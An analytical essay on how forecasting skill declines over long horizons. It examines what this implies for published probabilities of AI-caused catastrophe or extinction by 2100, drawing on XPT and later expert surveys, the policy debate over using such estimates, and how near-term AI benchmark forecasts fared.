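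### Events that can happen only once

In the two-party country, a forecaster with no useful knowledge left can still say 50% and do no worse than the base rate. An event that happens at most once, such as human extinction, has no comparable average because it can't be reversed. If its hazard is constant and above zero, the probability that it eventually happens is 100%. Everyone knows that it hasn't happened yet, so knowing the present state gives no forecaster an advantage, and their forecasts differ because they believe in different hazards.

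Small differences in hazard become large differences in cumulative risk.

| Hazard per year | Risk over 1 year | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 25 years | Risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 53% |

The first and last rows differ by less than one percentage point over a single year, and most people would describe both as "almost certainly not". Over 75 years they differ by 52 points. Short-range accuracy hardly helps in choosing between the two forecasts, because both score almost perfectly after a year in which the event doesn't happen.

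Waiting to see whether a rare event happens teaches us about its probability only slowly. Suppose someone thinks a hazard of 0.01% a year and a hazard of 1% a year are equally likely. The chance of 25 years passing without the event is 99.75% under the lower hazard and 78% under the higher one, so after 25 such years she should raise her confidence in the lower hazard from 50% to only 56%. An event with a hazard of 1% a year takes about 300 years to become 95% likely to have happened, so strong evidence against that hazard would require about 300 years without the event.

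Life insurers also forecast a one-time event, since each customer dies only once. They can do this because millions of earlier deaths have shown how the hazard rises with age, and that pattern changes slowly enough for old records to be useful. An event that happens once to each member of a large group is therefore among the easier things to forecast, at least for the group as a whole. When there is only one world to observe, forecasters have to estimate the hazard from theory, from analogies, or from the steps that would lead to the event.

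### What stays predictable

Population is the standard example of a slow variable. Everyone who will be 30 or older in 2055 has already been born, so a forecaster can count the people alive now and subtract likely deaths. Migration can make this estimate wrong for a single country but not for the world. The number of children in 2055 is harder to forecast because many of their parents have not yet decided whether to have children. Forecasts of total population therefore gradually get worse with distance, as people not yet born replace those already counted.

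Money can last in a similar way. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* says it is hard to find anyone who successfully predicted events centuries ahead. It mentions the founders of family fortunes as an arguable exception, since they may have predicted better than chance how their investments would affect distant heirs.

The two topics that Tetlock and colleagues scored fit this pattern fairly well. The researchers suggest that most of the proliferation experts' reasoning came down to four questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could persuade it to stop. The answers can stay the same for decades, and building a bomb takes years even after a government decides to do it. In 1997, one expert wrote that India and Pakistan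 were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. All three kept roughly to that schedule. Tetlock and colleagues chose that example knowing the outcome, but they say the pattern of forecasts suggests that the reasoning was common among the experts.

Border changes also have slow causes, such as ethnic divisions and weak governments, but these can persist for decades without a border moving. The timing of a change may depend on one leader's decision or one lost battle. Slow causes help a forecaster only to the extent that they determine the outcome.

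### Where AI development fits

Parts of AI development resemble the slow cases. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so today's construction helps predict how much computing power will be available several years from now. Computing has also followed steadier trends than most technologies, and Albright thinks this is why past forecasts about it did well.

If progress is exponential, forecasting errors can grow even when the trend is steady. Two forecasters who agree about the present but expect computing power to double every 12 months and every 18 months will disagree by a factor of ten after a decade. If AI systems also speed up the research that improves them, a small early difference in pace could widen much faster, and this positive feedback would make past rates a poor guide. Negative feedback is possible too, because an accident could lead companies and governments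 to slow down, much as sanctions have slowed some weapons programmes. The strength of each effect is one of the main things forecasters of AI risk can disagree about, and they cannot settle it with data from before either effect took hold.

Decisions about AI also resemble decisions about borders. A few companies and governments make many of the important AI decisions and can reverse them in weeks, while a population or an industrial base changes over decades.

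The hazard of an AI catastrophe is even harder to predict. Demographers can count people and insurers can estimate death rates from past deaths, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Predicting the factors that change slowly helps only a little. A forecaster could know almost exactly how much computing power the world will have in 2035 and still not know whether the hazard that year will be 0.01% or 1%.

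## What does the decline imply for a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100?

Forecasters usually estimate the risk of AI catastrophe as one probability for the whole period up to 2100. Their estimates differ by factors of ten and sometimes of a hundred or more. Forecasts also become less accurate as they extend further into the future, which seems like a good reason to doubt all of these estimates.

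### The estimates in dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT between June and October 2022. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The first four rows of the table give the XPT's median answers about AI, taken from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The last two rows come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of its standing panel of experts in May and June 2026.

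| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, if AI progress is slow | Experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
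| Catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | Experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two scenarios in the 2026 survey describe AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An expert who gave the median forecast for each scenario and thought the two equally likely would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

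It is hard to tell whether expert opinion has moved since 2022, because the 2022 and 2026 estimates come from different groups of experts. The 2026 experts gave 10% even for rapid AI progress, while the XPT's AI experts gave 12% without assuming any particular pace. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. These figures are from the tournament's report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 2026 panel also includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders.

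Medians hide much of the disagreement among forecasters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but point to the spread of its answers. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and a quarter put it at or below a figure too close to zero to read off the chart. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, according to the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

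In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. These figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's, because the definition of existential catastrophe here also includes outcomes in which people survive with very low well-being.

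How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. One of the institute's employees thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower an estimate by a factor of 600, while the experts' and superforecasters'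 medians for AI extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of only about eight.

### From a long horizon to an unreliable number

The argument against relying on such estimates can be put in five steps.

1. Forecasters lose skill as the horizon lengthens.
2. At more than seventy years they have little or no skill left.
3. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 looks more than seventy years ahead.
4. Such an estimate therefore tells us little about the real risk.
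5. Governments should not impose costly restrictions because of estimates that tell us little.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion about policy with a broader argument. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or her own forecasting record.

Insurers can estimate risks from past cases. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory helps estimate the risk from asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and calculate how much energy it would take to wreck global agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed to match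 a human brain, which doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three obstacles to relying on a forecaster's record here: an AI catastrophe is unlike anything she has been scored on, it is rare, and it is far away. They think researchers have the best chance of overcoming the third. So a reader who finds a flaw in the argument about distance in time still has to address the other two obstacles.

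### Nobody has measured skill at seventy years

The claim that forecasters have little or no skill at predicting events seventy years ahead is an extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts only up to 25 years ahead, and the older technology forecasts did not include probabilities.

How far skill falls depends on which topic one extrapolates from. The proliferation experts' skill against the base rate fell slowly between 10 and 25 years. If it kept fading at that rate, about a fifth of the possible gain over the base rate would remain at 75 years. The border forecasters' skill would be down to about 0.2%. Both figures rest on rounded scores and a simple model, and we can't tell from the data which topic an AI catastrophe resembles. It is reasonable to guess that little or no skill would remain at 75 years, but the evidence doesn't rule out a fifth of the possible gain.

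Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing score is further off. If so, long-range forecasts are less careful as well as less informed. But the same pattern would appear if the worried group expected dangerous AI to arrive in ten or twenty years, since that belief implies little risk next year and a lot by 2100.

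### Falling back on a prior

When careful forecasters lose skill, they move their estimates towards the base rate. An AI catastrophe has no useful base rate, so a careful estimate moves towards a prior, the probability a person would give before hearing the forecast. This prior need not be close to zero.

Suppose a forecaster says 10%, and a reader whose prior is 0.1% wants to give the two figures equal weight. The average of the probabilities is about 5%. The other common method is to average the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

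√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/95

which is a probability of about 1%. With the same forecast, prior and weights, the two methods differ by a factor of five.

The two ways of averaging suit different kinds of doubt. Averaging probabilities suits a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecaster's reasoning is sound and the risk is 10%, and a 50% chance that the reasoning is worthless and the risk is 0.1%. Averaging log odds suits a reader who thinks the forecaster has real evidence but has overrated its strength. Moving from 0.1% to 10% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 111. Evidence half as strong on the logarithmic scale multiplies them by about 10.5.

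The choice of method also determines how much the prior matters. The table keeps the forecast at 10% and the weights equal.

| Reader's prior | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 7.1% |

A reader who averages probabilities will get an estimate of 5% or more whatever her prior, but if she averages log odds instead, her estimate will depend almost entirely on her prior.

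People disagree about the prior for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. Someone who thinks of AI as one more hazard in an ordinary century might start near the 0.0043% that superforecasters gave for human extinction from natural causes by 2100. Someone who compares AI to past encounters between societies with very unequal technology would start far higher. titotal warns against treating ignorance as a reason to say 5%. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5% because a lower figure would seem overconfident, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

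The warning is sound, but it doesn't supply a low prior for AI catastrophe. Geologists can correct a bad eruption forecast because they have a record of eruptions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no equivalent record exists for AI, and if they are right, there is no agreed prior either. The loss of forecasting skill over long horizons can therefore weaken the case for 10% without supporting 0.01%. Moving a forecast toward a prior to allow for this loss can even raise it. If a superforecaster says 0.01% and the reader's prior is 1%, giving them equal weight yields 0.5% when averaging probabilities and 0.1% when averaging log odds.

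Equal weights are only an assumption. In the earlier example of two parties alternating in power, the best forecast's distance from the long-run average shrank to a share L^t of its starting value after *t* years. Over the 74 years to 2100, that share would be nearly half at the proliferation experts' rate of decline and about 5% at the border forecasters' rate. With a prior of 0.1% in place of the long-run average, a 10% forecast would become 4.8% at the first rate and 0.6% at the second.

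A reader should also ask whether the forecaster has already made this adjustment. Someone who says 10% may have found the arguments for 30% persuasive but lowered her estimate because such arguments often fail. Lowering it again would count the same doubt twice. PredictionBook's hobbyists did not lower their long-range forecasts enough, but many of them had probably never thought about the problem, whereas the XPT's participants spent months on their answers.

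Loss of skill makes estimates noisier without making them too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe are also too high. Their reasons are that people go into AI research partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. titotal lists biases in both directions. Films about killer machines may make a catastrophe easier to imagine, while the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present may make it harder. If the upward biases are stronger, a reader should cut the estimates further, but nobody has measured these biases. Superforecasters belong to the forecasting community and gave low figures, which is some evidence against a large upward bias in that community.

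### How much of the risk is seventy years away?

A catastrophe in any year up to 2100 would count towards this probability, so someone who expects dangerous AI soon is mostly forecasting the next quarter-century.

The table compares two hypothetical forecasters. Both think that AI able to cause a catastrophe has a 10% chance of causing one soon after it arrives, but they disagree about when it will arrive. The last three rows place each period's risk at the middle of that period, and the last two also use the rates of decline from the proliferation and border forecasts.

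| | Expects early arrival | Expects late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2035 | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival in 2036–2050 | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of arrival in 2051–2100 | 20% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 7% |
| Share of that risk by 2050 | 78% | 29% |
| Average distance of the risk | 19 years | 39 years |
| Share of the estimate kept, slow decline | 84% | 69% |
| Share of the estimate kept, fast decline | 57% | 26% |

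The forecaster who expects an early arrival puts 7 of her 9 percentage points before the end of 2050. Discounting her whole estimate as a 74-year forecast would leave about 5% of it at the faster rate of decline, but discounting each part according to its own distance would leave more than half. The forecaster who expects a late arrival has a similar total, but most of it lies beyond the range at which anyone has scored forecasts like these. The argument that distant forecasts are unreliable is therefore much stronger against his estimate. It applies equally to a sceptic who expects little risk before 2050 and gives a confident low figure for the rest of the century.

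Real forecasters spread the risk more evenly than the first of these two. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2050 was 42% of their median for 2100, and the superforecasters' was 34%. In the 2026 survey it was half in both scenarios. Superforecasters put extinction especially late, with only 8% of the risk by 2050. (These shares are rough, because the median answers for two dates may come from different people.)

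The experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the danger followed soon after AGI and were the same whenever AGI arrived, half of the century's risk would come by 2050.

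How far ahead we have to forecast depends on whether the danger comes soon after the technology arrives. If the danger is instead a steady 0.2% a year from the moment the technology exists, the early arrival dates in the table give a total of about 9.5% by 2100. That is almost the same as before, but only about a fifth of it falls by 2050. People who think the danger peaks when AI first becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because nobody will yet know how to control it, therefore don't have to forecast as far ahead as people who expect a constant danger.

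The XPT's participants seem to disagree about how soon after AGI's arrival the danger would come. After the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction. The AI experts' medians were 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, so they put most of the danger within a few decades of arrival. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 3%, which puts two-thirds of the danger between 2100 and 2200. Only 23 AI experts answered, and the question did not specify what counted as extinction.

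A risk concentrated in the early part of the century is still hard to estimate, because the arrival dates are themselves forecasts, and past forecasts of when a technology would arrive were poor more than ten years ahead. A catastrophe would also be unprecedented whether it came early or late. But events will begin to test the estimate sooner. If 2050 passes without a catastrophe, the first forecaster in the table should cut her estimate from 9% to about 2% for the rest of the century.

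### What governments should do with the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these probabilities. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They don't oppose forecasting as research or as an aid to companies' private decisions.

Their reason is that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would limit the companies and users who benefit from open models. A government owes those people an explanation, and it cannot give one unless the forecaster explains the estimate.

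A forecaster with a long record on similar questions can ask people to trust her probability even if she can't fully explain it. Nobody has such a record for forecasts fifty or seventy years ahead, so a government can't ask the public to take a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 on trust. It can still give the reasons behind the number, such as what AI systems have done in tests or what their developers have an incentive to do. People can examine those reasons whatever they think of forecasting.

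One reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that the uncertainty also applies to their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. The reader adds that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mention only the case in which it is negligible.

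They partly answer this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of evidence falls on high estimates because advocates of restrictions cite them to justify limiting other people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for a government deciding whether to coerce someone, but it is less convincing as a complete rule, because the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk either. Better forecasts would not settle whether the burden falls on those who would restrict the technology or on those who would build it, because that is a question about rights and fairness.

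Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about officials using these probabilities in cost-benefit calculations. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 million people. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save 8 million lives on average if the risk were 10%, 800,000 if it were 1%, and 8,000 if it were 0.01%. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 1% because of the long horizon would still leave a strong case for an expensive policy. The case would be much weaker at 0.01%, and officials can't determine from the evidence on forecasting accuracy which of these figures to use.

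For smaller decisions, the official may not need to choose between the estimates, because people who disagree about whether to halt AI development can still agree on where the next research grant should go. The institute asked the XPT's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of eight. But when the institute asked them to divide $50 billion, assuming nobody was spending anything yet, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first.

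Another reader of the essay raised a problem that would remain even if the estimates were accurate. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single probability for 2100 already includes a guess about what people will do. Some XPT teams gave successful regulation as a reason for a low forecast, and some experts in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. An estimate of 1% that assumes governments will act is therefore a poor argument against acting, and high estimates that assume governments won't act have the same problem.

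Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that dropping the numbers would not remove the guesswork. A government that calls the risk negligible is also making a forecast, one that is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example that supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower, and they take this as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But they could see how much they disagreed with Khan only because she gave a number as well as calling herself an optimist.

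Forecasters who give numbers are also easier to hold accountable. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%. The first also gives a 2% chance that an AI-driven cyberattack will black out a large city by 2030, and the second gives a 60% chance. If the attack happens, the first person has to explain what she missed, and she should probably raise her estimate for 2100 by a much larger factor than the second person. If it doesn't, the second person has to explain why he thought it was likely. Either way, their estimates for 2100 remain unscored, so this accountability is useful only to the extent that accuracy about 2030 predicts accuracy about the rest of the century.

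## Do near-term AI forecasts show whose estimate for 2100 to trust?

The XPT's organisers asked the same 169 people about the next few years and about 2100, to test whether the best near-term forecasters tended to give high or low estimates of long-run risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them.

### The first 38 answers

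The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. Another was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

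| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four results, so it seems more accurate to count them as one surprise, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the first four ratios in the last column would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were separate surprises.

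Forecasters had made the same mistake before. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 blog post, reports that the first year's MATH and MMLU scores were in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. The post's author had commissioned the forecasts from a forecasting platform.

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress rather than too little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

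Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly in the bottom 3% of a ranking.

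Individual participants still failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A no-change rule can do well on average and still fail badly on AI benchmarks, where scores climbed quickly, so its success is no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

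### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This leaves open whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions. The 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly, and that noise can hide a real link between accuracy and beliefs about 2100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true correlation between skill and those beliefs is 0.3, and that luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in measured accuracy. The measured correlation would then average 0.15, and a study of 169 people would miss a correlation of that size about half the time.

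Even a strong correlation would not have shown whose estimate to trust. If the most accurate participants had all given low figures, we would know what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, but we would still have to assume that they are accurate over that distance too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that counts anything beyond five years as long-term, suggested checking whether people who are well calibrated on shorter forecasts are also well calibrated on longer ones. Hardly anyone has the data to do this for AI forecasts beyond five years.

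Before the institute published these scores, some writers had cited superforecasters' general record as a reason to prefer their lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of the risk of a biological catastrophe to experts' because participants who gave lower risks were better at predicting what other participants would say, those who gave high risks showed signs of a bias toward pessimism, and the scant evidence on track records favoured superforecasters. Some of that evidence came from forecasts of what development programmes would achieve, where superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges that contained the result. The paper acknowledges that this is very different from forecasting catastrophes over a century. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust every estimate of extinction risk, but they also say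 that any weight should go to the forecasting experts, because past research found that subject experts do worse.

The XPT scores weaken the argument from track records, since the two groups tied overall and the experts were more accurate on AI. The scores don't affect the other two reasons, which don't depend on who was right about events up to 2025.

The experts' better record on AI does little to support their higher estimates for 2100. A probability of AI catastrophe combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and benchmark scores are evidence mainly about arrival. Even when XPT participants assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times without that assumption. Judging by those answers, most of the disagreement would remain even if every superforecaster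 adopted the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought that outcome very likely. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out whether people who forecast well at five to eight years have different views on long-run risk, which the 2025 data could not show.

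### Later forecasts missed in both directions

If everyone underestimated AI in 2022, one might correct every AI forecast upward. Other records show that this would often make forecasts worse.

In Metaculus's review of all its resolved AI questions, the community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result further from 50%, scored 0.182. A critic had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of the questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In nearly a quarter of its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on these questions.

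The reply works if chance means always forecasting 50%, but the base rate is harder to beat. If the AI questions resolved yes 32% of the time, as questions on the site did in niplav's data, always forecasting 32% would have scored about 0.218. Relative to that score, the community would have a skill of 5% and the weighted forecast 16%, which are real but small advantages.

The same review covers 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The community scored 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off, while spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range scored 0.172. Anyone with a rough idea of the plausible values would beat an even spread, so this comparison is also generous. Metaculus warns that a good record over its AI questions, which range from export bans to company strategy, doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular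 one.

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about a year ahead for their predictions for the end of 2025, which can now be checked. Most were early in their careers and worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

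| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
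| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. The revenue forecasts show how trend extrapolation fails. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. The survey also gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Correcting that figure would not have been enough, because tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

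The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that the rating for cyberattacks would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance for models acting autonomously. It gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, however. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be resolved.

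People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. The XPT found the same kind of result for a different belief. This is partly because people can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about their importance. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil disagrees with people like Lifland largely about how well benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't resolve that.

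Alarm about AI didn't prevent people from forecasting well either. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst results came from overestimating progress on benchmarks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster graded her own entry and found that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

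AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 its writers graded their predictions for 2025, dividing the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate for each measurable prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that, overall, AI progressed roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

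The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, whereas averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The writers graded their own predictions, although they published each one with its result. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A pace measured over less than a year is weak evidence about the next four years, especially for people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

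Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel have since erred in the other direction. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different ones together, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the total.

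In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two, with seven months of the year left.

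The direction of the error therefore depended on who was forecasting and what they were asked. The XPT's superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI 2027 overestimated it, except on revenue, and a survey with many respondents who shared the concerns in AI 2027 was about right on benchmarks. Adjusting all of these forecasts upward by the XPT's error would make AI 2027 less accurate.

### What near-term questions are good for

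People can find out that their picture of AI is wrong by checking forecasts of the next few years against what happens. Someone who gave only a 2.3% chance to AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 can now correct her model of AI progress before using it for decisions about 2030.

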